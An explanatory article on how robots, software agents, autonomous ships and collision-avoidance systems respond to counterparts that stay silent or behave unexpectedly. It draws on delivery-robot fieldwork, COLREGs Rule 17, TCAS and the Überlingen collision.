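# How AI agents should respond to counterparts that do not respond or behave unexpectedly

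## What an agent can do when another does not respond

A delivery robot in a corridor asks a person to move, and the person stays put. The robot has to do something next, even if it only waits, and it cannot directly find out why the request had no effect.

Ships, aircraft, automated cars, programs and governments sometimes have to decide what to do when a counterpart does not respond. A *counterpart* is any other agent, person, vehicle, program or institution whose behaviour affects an agent's own outcome. Agents rely on signals to coordinate with counterparts, such as a horn, a radio call or a message over a network. A counterpart is *unresponsive* if it gives no sign of having received or acted on a signal, whatever the reason. Sailors, pilots, engineers and game theorists have developed rules for this situation. The rules differ a good deal, largely because the likely reasons for silence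 and the consequences of a wrong guess also differ.

### Reasons for silence

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports more than 120 hours of fieldwork on sidewalk delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. The robots honk at people in their path or play a recorded voice that says "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass". One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was absorbed in a smartphone. Presumably, this person had not noticed the robot. In that case, the agent should next try a *stronger signal*, which is a repeated or clearer message that doesn't change the counterpart's options or their consequences. This takes little effort and may well work.

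A person can also notice a request without understanding it. A blind participant in *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of navigation robots for blind people, expected trouble with people who did not hear or were busy, and also mentioned speaking little of any foreign language. Speaking louder does not help with a language barrier, but a gesture or a picture might. In *Out of my way!*, Friedman, Goedicke and colleagues sent a remotely driven robot through office parties to ask guests to move out of its path. They thought requests failed because the robot could not get guests' attention or because guests did not understand that they needed to move.

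Other counterparts understand a request but cannot comply with it. Cheon and Shin talked to shop workers whose job now included loading robots. If a worker did not open the lid in time, the app kept beeping and then the phone rang. One worker said, "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up." Each extra alert distracted workers from the work that would have stopped the alerts. An agent can help in such cases by allowing more time, asking for less, or finding another way to reach the same goal.

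An agent cannot tell from the outside whether a person is refusing to move or is unable to. A person who has understood the request and decided to stay has in effect answered, so repeating it adds nothing. The agent can give way, offer better terms, or take the matter to someone with authority over the corridor. It should also consider that the refusal may be justified. Cheon and Shin coin the term "robot privilege" for the expectation that people will yield to robots, and a person standing in a public place has no obvious duty to clear it for a machine. Some people who seem to refuse may not think the request is their responsibility. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* reports that, in tests in an airport-like setting, people helped more willingly when they themselves blocked the robot than when it asked them to move somebody else's things.

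The counterpart may also be unable to respond because a program has crashed, a vehicle has stalled or a person has collapsed. The agent should route around a failed machine and get help for a collapsed person. It is also possible that there was no counterpart, for example because the agent's software classified a coat stand as a human being, in which case the sensor needs checking. The Seoul robots classify obstacles before they signal. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), which also draws on walks alongside robots, reports that the robot honked only when a person blocked it and stayed silent for banners, boxes, dogs and other delivery robots. This avoids some pointless honking, as long as the classification is right.

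### Silence and surprise

Silence is the absence of an expected action, and surprise is an action the agent's model did not allow for. A counterpart is *unanticipated* if its kind or behaviour lies outside the model. Some passers-by in Seoul blocked the robots for fun or touched their sensors, and a delivery rider told Cheon and Shin that everyone pokes or taps the robot at least once. A robot whose model of pedestrians contains only "moves aside" and "does not move aside" does not account for somebody who comes closer to play.

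An agent can weigh known explanations for a counterpart's silence against one another, but when the counterpart's behavior is surprising, the agent's list is missing an explanation. Evidence can't fill the gap, because an explanation that starts with probability zero stays at zero. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical agent with no category for "unknown" that classifies a rare but harmless heart rhythm as cardiac arrest and delivers a high-voltage shock. One remedy is to keep a reserve category, "something else", with a small probability and a cautious action attached. The paper's own design raises a flag whenever an observation differs from every anticipated outcome by more than a preset margin.

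### The options, and the word "escalate"

The robot in the corridor can wait, which takes time but gives a slow or busy counterpart a chance to act. It can send a stronger signal. It can give way by backing up or taking another route, as Cheon and Shin saw a robot do, silently, for a barking dog. It can act alone, following a plan that works whatever the counterpart does, such as edging past along the wall. It can make a *referral*, which passes the decision to a human or another authority. Or it can stop and abandon the task. Any of these can be the agent's *fallback*, which is what it does once its normal behavior is no longer justified. A referral works only if the human or authority responds. People can rely on an agent to stop when told only if it has *interruptibility*, which means that they can stop or override it and that it neither learns nor acts to prevent them.

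Writers use "escalate" for three different moves. NAVER LABS Europe describes a delivery robot with a three-step policy that "escalates urgency" from soft beeps and subtle lights to motion and a polite message on a screen. Each step makes the signal clearer without leaving the bystander worse off. Almohammadi and colleagues write "escalate to human" when the agent hands the decision to a person, which is the common usage in software. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) use the word for raising the pressure in a conflict. They describe a threat as usually the last "conflict escalation step", and they tested one in which a cleaning robot warned that it would call security if the person did not comply.

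An instruction to "escalate after two failed attempts" could mean beeping louder, phoning a supervisor or making threats. It helps to call the first a stronger signal and the second a referral, and to keep *escalation* for actions, such as threats, that make things harder or more dangerous for the counterpart.

Escalation in this narrow sense has a doubtful record even in mild settings. In Babel and colleagues' two online studies, with 61 and 93 participants, friendly and neutral requests led to higher acceptance and compliance than negative ones, and some commands and threats produced fear and reactance (the urge to resist pressure). Participants said what they would do in an imagined scene, which is weak evidence of how they would act in a real one.

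### What a second silence is worth

How persistently an agent should follow up depends on why its counterpart has not responded. Bayes' rule shows how the probability of each explanation changes as the silence continues. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that after one unanswered request, the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the person not having noticed, 0.3 to the person being unable to comply (for example, because a trolley is blocking their way) and 0.1 to refusal. A louder request would go unanswered with probability 0.3 if the person had not noticed the first one, and with probability 1 if they cannot or will not move. The robot makes the louder request, and the person still does not respond.

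Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of this second silence under that explanation, then divides each product by their sum, here 0.58, so that the results add up to one.

| Explanation (invented numbers) | Before | Chance of a second silence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Cannot comply | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
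| Refuses | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The louder request had a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of working. Repeating it has a chance of 0.31 × 0.7, or about 0.22. Inability is now the most likely explanation, and pressuring someone who cannot move only causes distress. The case for pushing harder is therefore weaker, even though the common impulse is to shout.

The probability of refusal has also risen, from 0.1 to 0.17, and a threat might move someone who is refusing. But inability and refusal predict silence equally well, so more silence cannot help the robot tell them apart. The odds stay at three to one in favour of inability however many times the person fails to respond, and a policy of threatening would threaten three people who cannot move for every one who will not. The robot needs a different test. For example, it could back off half a metre to open a gap that a boxed-in person would use.

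The result also depends on the 0.3 figure. If the corridor is so noisy that a louder request goes unnoticed nine times in ten, the probability of "not noticed" falls only from 0.6 to 0.57. The second silence then provides almost no information, and switching to a better channel is more useful than repeating the request again.

### When stopping is safe

If the agent can neither get an answer nor find a way round, stopping is the natural fallback. Engineers have a vocabulary for this, which they built for faults inside a machine. A *fail-safe* design turns a failure into a state of low danger; a *fail-operational* design keeps the system working. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, give exact versions. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under a given combination of faults, a system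 is

- fail-operational if it stays in a safe state and still provides its function with at least nominal performance;
- fail-degraded if it stays in a safe state and provides its function with less than nominal performance, like a combustion engine in "limp home" mode;
- fail-safe if it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in order to maintain a safe state;
- fail-unsafe if it cannot maintain a safe state.

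Whether a system is fail-safe depends on which combination of faults occurs, so the same car can be fail-safe for one fault and fail-unsafe for another.

Whether a part of a system can safely stop depends on the parts around it. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system in which two electric motors move the same rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops exerting torque. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less than that but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B supplies too little, motor A's shutdown leaves the car without adequate steering.

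The same applies to a vehicle in traffic. A car that pulls over after a fault forces other road users to adapt. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should end up in a stable stopped state, called its *minimal risk condition*, but even this state may exceed the accepted level of risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies this definition to remotely driven vehicles that lose the connection to their operator, where the driver is the unresponsive counterpart. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that a system has to be fail-operational if switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. This requires redundant equipment and a time limit for reaching safety.

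Stopping also sends a signal, even if nobody intended it. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of robots in transit spaces, describes an airport cleaning robot that stopped directly in the path of two groups of pedestrians. They could not tell whether it was yielding or about to move, and they split and walked around it on both sides. The robot soon moved off into the new path of a mother and child. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they arrived.

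### A response written in advance

A *graduated response* is a sequence of steps, fixed in advance, that runs from the mildest to the last resort. Each step has a trigger. Friedman and colleagues used a short sequence with a robot at their office parties. In the fullest version, the robot blew air at the person with a fan, showed a text and played a sound, and repeated this up to four times. If this had not worked after five minutes, the researchers recorded a failure and the robot drove around the person if it could.

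Almohammadi and colleagues propose a longer scheme for software agents, with eight steps labelled RT0 to RT7, and describe a version for an agent that looks after elderly residents.

| Step | In general | In elderly care |
|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Continue, with passive monitoring | Monitor and log |
| RT1 | Log the anomaly, do not intervene | Unobtrusive spoken prompt |
| RT2 | Switch to a slower or safer mode | Reminder timed to the situation |
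| RT3 | Request more sensing or an explanation | Stronger reminder that requires acknowledgement |
| RT4 | Notify a human or another agent, without waiting for a reply | Notify a caregiver |
| RT5 | Interrupt what the agent is doing | Automatic safety check or precautionary intervention |
| RT6 | Switch to a fail-safe configuration | Ask a caregiver to intervene |
| RT7 | Hand over to a human or an emergency protocol | Call the emergency services |

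None of these steps is meant to make the situation harder or more dangerous for the resident, so none is an escalation in the narrow sense. RT3 is a stronger signal in the elderly-care version, and RT7 is a referral.

A score between 0 and 1 selects the step:

score = min(1, P × S / T), where P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

Here n is the number of prompts the agent has recently sent. S is a weighted sum of how slowly the person responds, how often they refuse and how often they give up. T is a "trust buffer" that starts at 1 and shrinks as friction builds up. In the paper's example, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5. Together with some refusals and abandoned exchanges, this gives S = 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, the score is 0.27. After five, with T at 0.6, it is 0.56. By the same formula, a sixth would take the score past 0.6, the trigger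 for RT5 or RT6. From 0.8 upwards, only RT7 remains. Prompts raise the score because the design assumes that each unwanted interruption is more irritating than the last. The Bayes example gives a different reason against more prompting, which is that the prompts are probably not reaching anyone who can act on them.

The evidence for the scheme comes mainly from simulation. Over 100 simulated runs with frozen sensors, a sensor-only version failed silently 96% of the time and the full scheme never did. But no residents took part, the event rates were assumed, and "false alarms" were defined by the scheme's own threshold, not by actual harm. The scheme is more useful as an example, because its gaps show which parts a graduated response needs.

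An agent first needs unambiguous triggers for each step. Almohammadi and colleagues' routing rules call for RT2 to RT4 when something surprising happens while the score is below 0.6, but their results assign those steps to any score between 0.4 and 0.6. A resident at 0.56 with no surprise gets a reminder on one reading and at most a spoken prompt on the other. Triggers must also let the agent skip steps. In the paper's example, when a resident at risk of falling tries to stand up, the agent should notify a caregiver immediately instead of giving a spoken prompt. A trigger is also only as reliable as the agent's sensing. *Investigating robot behaviors to resolve navigation blocks*, the study behind NAVER's three-step policy, stresses how difficult it is for robots with limited sensing to complete such a sequence with bystanders.

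Each step needs a time limit too, or the agent can wait indefinitely. A shopkeeper in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that when a parked bike blocks the robot, "it just waits until someone moves it". The last step should depend as little as possible on the counterpart that has failed to respond. Driving around the person meets that condition if there is room. Calling the emergency services also meets it, but they may not answer either, so the agent still needs something to do in the meantime.

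Designers most easily forget to specify when the agent should return to a milder step. In Almohammadi and colleagues' scheme, old prompts eventually drop out of the count, which lowers the score. But their formula for the trust buffer can only shrink it, although they write elsewhere that trust recovers. Their routing rules also set no condition for ending an emergency call. An agent that followed those formulas strictly would become permanently quicker to call for help after one afternoon of poor responses, even if the resident responded well from then on.

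## Ships whose counterpart fails to give way

Two ships on crossing courses may see each other a quarter of an hour or more before they would collide. If the ship that should give way keeps going, the other has to decide how long to wait. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) govern this decision. They amount to a graduated response written for human crews, which developers of autonomous ships now have to turn into software.

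### Why holding course is a duty

The crossing rules apply when two power-driven ships are in sight of each other and at risk of colliding. The ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way ship and must keep out of the way. The other is the stand-on ship and must keep its course and speed. Lords Briggs and Hamblen summarised these rules in the first collision appeal to reach the UK Supreme Court.

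The give-way ship can only plan its manoeuvre if it knows where the stand-on ship will be. Holding course is therefore more than a privilege, although the U.S. Coast Guard (1973) still put the older word "privileged" in brackets after "stand-on" when it explained the new rules. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that a steady course makes a ship easy to avoid, whereas two ships that both change course may collide. If two ships on a collision course at right angles both slow from 15 knots to 10 at the same moment, each to let the other go ahead, they will still collide, only later. The COLREGs address this problem by keeping one ship predictable while the other manoeuvres, whereas aircraft collision-avoidance systems coordinate both manoeuvres.

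The give-way ship must also make its intention visible. Rule 8, which *Steering and Sailing Rules* reproduces, requires a change of course or speed large enough for another ship to notice by eye or radar, if circumstances allow. A three-degree turn might prevent the collision, but it would look like no response to the stand-on ship.

### Rule 17, step by step

The guide *Rule 17* divides the stand-on ship's duties into three stages:

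1. It must keep its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking the action the rules require.
3. It must take whatever action will best help once the ships are so close that the give-way ship cannot prevent a collision alone.

According to the Coast Guard, the 1972 rules let the stand-on ship act somewhat earlier than before. Even if the stand-on ship acts, the give-way ship still has to keep clear.

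The stand-on ship doesn't have to work out why its counterpart is silent. The third stage applies "from any cause", in the words of the matching US inland rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*. The stand-on ship has the same duty whether the other crew is asleep, unable to steer or determined to go first.

In the second stage, a stand-on ship in a crossing must not turn to port (left) for a ship on its own port side, if circumstances allow, because the give-way ship may turn to starboard (right) at any moment. For example, suppose two equally fast ships are on course to collide at right angles. To pass behind each other, the stand-on ship turns 90 degrees to port just as the other turns 90 degrees to starboard. If both turns are instant, the ships are on a new collision course with as much time left as before.

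The text uses "shall" for this limit on port turns, which makes it stronger than a recommendation. Cheema, a captain who writes for the website Cult of Sea, nevertheless calls it a recommendation and refers sailors to Rule 2 if the situation demands something else. The limit applies only in the second stage. In the third, a ship may turn to port if that is the best way to avoid the collision.

Two other rules apply throughout. Rule 34(d) requires a ship that doubts whether the other is doing enough to sound at least five short, rapid blasts on its whistle, and the ship may also flash a light. Rule 2(b) allows a ship to depart from the rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger, for example if rocks prevent a stand-on ship from turning to starboard.

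### Seventeen minutes

Suppose both ships travel at 15 knots at right angles to each other. They close at 15 × √2, or about 21 knots. The COLREGs give no distances for the three stages, so their placement in this table is illustrative and assumes large ships in open water. The last column shows how far apart the ships would pass if the stand-on ship alone turned 30 degrees to starboard at that point.

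| Distance apart | Time to collision | Stage for the stand-on ship | Passing distance after a 30° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 17 minutes | Hold course and speed | 2,900 m |
| 3 nautical miles | 8.5 minutes | Signal doubt; may act if the other has clearly not responded | 1,400 m |
| 1 nautical mile | 2.8 minutes | Must act | 480 m |

For ships of equal speed, the passing distance is the current distance multiplied by the sine of half the angle of the turn. This assumes an instant turn, so real ships would pass closer.

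An early turn gains the most room, but it can spoil a manoeuvre the other ship is about to make. Suppose the give-way ship correctly turns 30 degrees to starboard when the ships are 6 nautical miles apart, so as to pass behind the stand-on ship. If the stand-on ship keeps its course and speed, they pass 2,900 metres apart. If it slows to 8 knots at the same moment, meaning to be helpful, they pass less than 1,000 metres apart, and if it slows to about 5.5 knots, they collide.

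The longer the stand-on ship waits, the less a turn achieves. A turn made when the ships are 1 nautical mile apart produces only a third of the passing distance that the same turn would have produced at 3. At 1 nautical mile, each ship is about 1,300 metres from the point where they would meet. If the give-way ship travels 1,300 metres forward during a hard turn (an invented figure), it can no longer be sure of avoiding the collision alone. A nimble ferry could still do so much later, so the start of the third stage depends on the give-way ship's handling, which the stand-on ship has to estimate.

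The whistle also has a limited range, typically 2 nautical miles for the largest ships, according to an annex to the COLREGs. In this example, the ships come within that range less than six minutes before the collision. A ship that has doubts earlier should use the light as well.

### When is it "apparent"?

A common objection to Rule 17 is that it leaves the start of the second stage to judgement. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, which makes the rules hard to program. It also cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. (That sample contains only collisions, so it doesn't show how often ships break the rules in ordinary traffic.)

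One approach is to set time limits, as *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does by writing the give-way rules as logical formulas. Once an encounter has persisted, the give-way ship must manoeuvre within a set time and resolve the collision risk within twice that time. This makes compliance easy to check, but the paper covers only the autonomous ship's own duty to give way. A system in the stand-on role would also have to allow for crews who use a different limit. The 2025 review describes another approach, which uses fuzzy logic to turn distance, speed and manoeuvrability into graded advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid".

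A third approach is to estimate what the other ship intends. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (Rothmund, Tengesdal and colleagues, 2022) does this with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates linked probabilities as new observations arrive. *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction* (Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues, 2025) extends the network to account for shallow water and planned routes. A ship that seems to be ignoring its duty to turn to starboard may be unable to turn because there is land on that side.

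The extended model starts with a probability of 0.98 that the other ship intends to follow the COLREGs. It also has probabilities for what that ship regards as a safe distance, how much time it regards as ample and which kind of encounter it thinks it is in. A give-way ship counts as behaving correctly if it

- makes a proper evasive manoeuvre,
- is already changing course, or
- holds course correctly while it still has more than ample time.

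Because of the third condition, early silence is weak evidence of the other ship's intentions. If the ship is still holding course as time runs out, fewer compliant intentions can explain its behaviour, and the probability of non-compliance rises. The model also has a reserve category, with a probability of 0.01, for behaviour the designers did not anticipate.

A simplified calculation shows how slowly the evidence builds up. It uses the model's 2% prior for non-compliance and assumes that non-compliant ships never turn. The shares of compliant ships in the table are invented.

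| Compliant ships that would have turned by now (invented) | Probability that a ship still holding course is non-compliant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 98% | 50% |

A stand-on ship designed to wait until non-compliance is more likely than not will therefore wait until nearly every compliant ship would have turned. The threshold should be lower if waiting for a non-compliant ship is worse than manoeuvring needlessly for a compliant one. If it is 20 times as bad (also an invented figure), the stand-on ship should act once the probability of non-compliance passes 1/21, or about 5%. That happens when roughly 60% of compliant ships would have turned.

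But if waiting is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1%, which is below the prior. The ship would never stand on for anyone, and other ships could no longer rely on it to hold its course. Designers therefore need to program the first stage as a constraint and compare harms only after that stage.

The result also depends on good data about when ships normally turn. Mahipala and colleagues took their settings from 1,377 encounters, 349 of them crossings, in Norwegian records from 2018 to 2021. The records come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position and course. The distribution for "ample time" is centred on 42 minutes, so in the example above, more than nine in ten compliant ships would already count as late at 6 nautical miles. The 42-minute figure is probably too high, because the algorithm measures the time from the start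 of each recorded encounter to the closest approach, whether or not a ship had manoeuvred by then. *Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control* (Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) instead examined how early ships tend to make avoidance manoeuvres, which is closer to what the stand-on ship needs to know.

### Tests against ships that break the rules

Mahipala and colleagues replayed several recorded encounters through their model. In one, two ships met head-on and both should have turned to starboard, but one headed for its next waypoint instead. After 120 seconds, the model already assigned a higher probability to that ship heading for its waypoint than to it trying to avoid the other ship. By 180 seconds, after the ship had turned sharply to port, the probability of an avoidance manoeuvre had fallen to zero.

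This shows that the model can recognise a ship that breaks the rules by turning the wrong way. A ship that keeps going is harder to recognise because it gives no such clue. The researchers also gave the model each waypoint, which they inferred from the recorded track. At sea, a stand-on ship would know the other ship's waypoint only if that ship shared its route or had a familiar pattern. The replays tested prediction but not the decision to manoeuvre, because nobody had to avoid anything in them. Mahipala and colleagues cite full-scale experiments in confined waters, published in 2024, that did use the earlier model to control a ship's avoidance manoeuvres.

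*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats the avoidance system as a black box and searches for behaviour by other ships that makes it fail. Each simulation contains the ship under test and two others, and a scenario counts as a failure if the tested ship collides with at least one of them. This can reveal weaknesses that tests based on ordinary traffic records would miss, since most recorded ships behave well. But some of the collisions may involve a track that no crew would follow, or may have been impossible for any avoidance system to prevent. Developers need to identify these cases before they blame the software.

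An autonomous ship also affects how its counterpart behaves. In *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic*, Mahipala, Tran and colleagues use a similar network to predict how a crewed ship will respond to an uncrewed one, and test it in simulation. Such responses could change over time. If crews learn that autonomous ships always take avoiding action at a distance of 3 nautical miles, some might stop giving way to them.

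### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code). The code is voluntary, applies to cargo ships, and took effect on 1 July 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

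The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones and requires them to follow the COLREGs. It therefore does not change the meaning of "apparent". Each autonomous ship must have a human master, on board or ashore, who can intervene. The means of overriding the navigation system must be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

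The code's main provisions on fallback concern the ship's own limits. Designers have to define an "operational envelope", which describes what the ship can do and under which conditions, including traffic. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and remote operators. The fallback has to avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea while the ship recovers. If the ship cannot stay within the fallback state, contingency plans apply. Losing the connection to the remote operators can also trigger a fallback.

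A fallback can conflict with Rule 17 if a fault occurs during an encounter. Suppose a stand-on ship whose fallback is to slow down loses its connection ten minutes before a possible collision, after the give-way ship has already turned to pass behind it. Slowing then brings the ships closer together, as in the 8-knot example. A designer could provide two fallback states, one that stops the ship in open water and one that holds course and speed until the other ship has passed, with Rule 17 still in force. The code allows for more than one fallback state, and the ship's safety record has to list the conditions for entering each.

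## Aircraft whose counterpart ignores the collision warning

The two aircraft that collided over the German town of Überlingen in 2002 were approaching each other at about 700 knots. Their crews received instructions to avoid each other only 36 seconds before the collision, whereas the ships in the earlier example had 17 minutes. A crew with so little time can't watch what the other aircraft does, signal its doubts and then decide. Large aircraft therefore carry a system that directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews should act immediately, unlike a stand-on ship, which at first holds its course. The plan fails if both aircraft climb or both descend.

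### How TCAS II chooses who climbs

Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains its logic. The German air accident bureau's report on the Überlingen collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), gives the warning times that apply above about 20,000 feet.

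1. TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. The time the reply takes gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude.
2. Every second, TCAS extends both flight paths in a straight line and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
3. If a conflict is 48 seconds away, TCAS issues a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"). The crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not manoeuvre yet.
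4. If the conflict persists at 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". It first compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the lowest vertical speed that gives enough.
5. TCAS tells the other aircraft's TCAS not to climb, or not to descend. If both systems choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to switch.

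TCAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory after issuing it, but it never flies the aircraft. It therefore depends on the crews of both aircraft, and either may fail to respond.

### What one crew can achieve alone

TCAS assumes that a pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g. Suppose a crew in level flight has 25 seconds' warning and has to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The aircraft stays level for the first 5 seconds. A quarter of g adds about 8 feet a second every second, so the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach its climb rate and gains about 39 feet in that time. In the remaining 16.9 seconds it gains another 422 feet, for a total of about 460 feet.

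| What the crews do, starting at the same altitude | Vertical separation |
|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | 920 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | 460 feet |
| One follows, the other makes the same manoeuvre | None |

A crew that obeys the collision warning is reasonably safe even if the other aircraft does nothing. Researchers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who responds in 5 seconds has 460 feet of vertical separation, and one who takes 10 seconds still has about 335 feet. But responding quickly does not help if the other aircraft makes the same manoeuvre.

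### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north near Lake Constance, and a Tupolev 154M with 69 people on board was flying west. Both were at 36,000 feet and managed from Zurich, where one controller was working two positions while his colleague rested. Technicians had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct phone lines for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

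The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
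| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to increase its descent |
| 13 | The Boeing reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb |

When the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, the copilot pointed this out. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller's second call ended the discussion. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

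The Tupolev's crew did not follow the TCAS instruction, but it promptly obeyed a contradictory one that the controller, whom it had good reason to trust, had given 7 seconds earlier. The BFU could not determine why the instructor preferred the controller's instruction. He may have doubted that TCAS could overrule a controller, or he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

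If the Tupolev had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the crews would probably have survived. By the calculation above, the Boeing's descent alone would have produced about 740 feet of separation with 36 seconds' warning. The Boeing's crew did what TCAS required, but when they followed the advisory to descend faster, the altitude difference between the aircraft shrank, because the advisory was still based on the Tupolev climbing when it was already descending.

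The rules at the time did not settle whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS when their instructions conflicted. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to "Climb, climb" as a recommendation but prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. International guidance left pilots free to use their "best judgement".

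The BFU considers the only sensible procedure to be following a resolution advisory immediately and telling the controller afterwards. The advisory takes account of what the other crew is being told to do, which the pilots don't know. Pilots are responsible for their aircraft, however, and may know something that TCAS does not. US guidance allowed exceptions if following the advisory would endanger the flight, or if the crew could definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing, but on a dark night with no visual references they could not reliably judge its altitude or direction. Under later US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond takes responsibility for safe separation, but this does not help the other crew.

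### Reversing the advisory

TCAS could have rescued the situation by telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which the Tupolev was already doing. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that such a reversal would have prevented the collision. Both aircraft had version 7 of TCAS II, which could reverse an advisory, but only if

- the new direction promised more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet;
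- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction;
- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory; and
- at least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision.

The designers wanted to keep reversals rare so that pilots would trust the system. At Überlingen, the aircraft descended almost together and were still less than 100 feet apart vertically eight seconds before the collision, so the second condition for a reversal was not met. The rule was meant to identify the wrong direction, but it failed when both aircraft moved in that direction.

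MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test the TCAS logic, describes a change proposed in 2004 after European observers found that reversals worked poorly when one aircraft ignored its advisory. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, version 7.1 improves reversals in a "vertical chase", in which one aircraft follows the other up or down. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that US and European standards bodies approved the specification in 2008 and that Europe later made this version compulsory.

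A reversal still needs time to work. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, both descending at 1,500 feet a minute, when TCAS tells one to climb at that rate. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulate pilots who respond to a changed advisory after 3 seconds and accelerate at a third of g, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. With those figures, the separation would be as follows.

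| Time left when TCAS reverses the advisory | Separation if the other aircraft keeps descending |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 480 feet |
| 8 seconds | 130 feet |
| 4 seconds | 5 feet |

A reversal at the 4-second limit of version 7 would therefore be almost useless. TCAS has to detect the problem much earlier, when it is harder to tell a crew going the wrong way from one about to correct itself.

A reversal also assumes that the disobedient crew will keep moving in the same direction. The Tupolev's pilot began to pull up about 5 seconds before the collision. If a disobedient crew changes direction just as the other crew reverses, both aircraft may again climb or descend together. Coordination reduces this risk because the disobedient crew now hears an advisory that matches what it is doing, but that crew has already ignored TCAS once. The obedient crew has to do the opposite of what it was just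 told. Kochenderfer and colleagues regard the change as a fix for a specific situation and argue that greater robustness requires a different design.

Version 7.1 also replaced an advisory that pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but monitoring in Europe found many cases in which they climbed or descended faster. The new advisory is "Level off, level off". These pilots were trying to comply, so a clearer message was a better remedy than a reversal.

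### How reliably do pilots respond?

Radar recordings show that pilots do not always respond in the standard way assumed in the design of TCAS. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer report significant variation in how soon and how strongly pilots respond, and Kochenderfer and colleagues also found departures from the assumed behavior. Neither paper gives the share of pilots who comply, so it is unclear how often the assumption fails.

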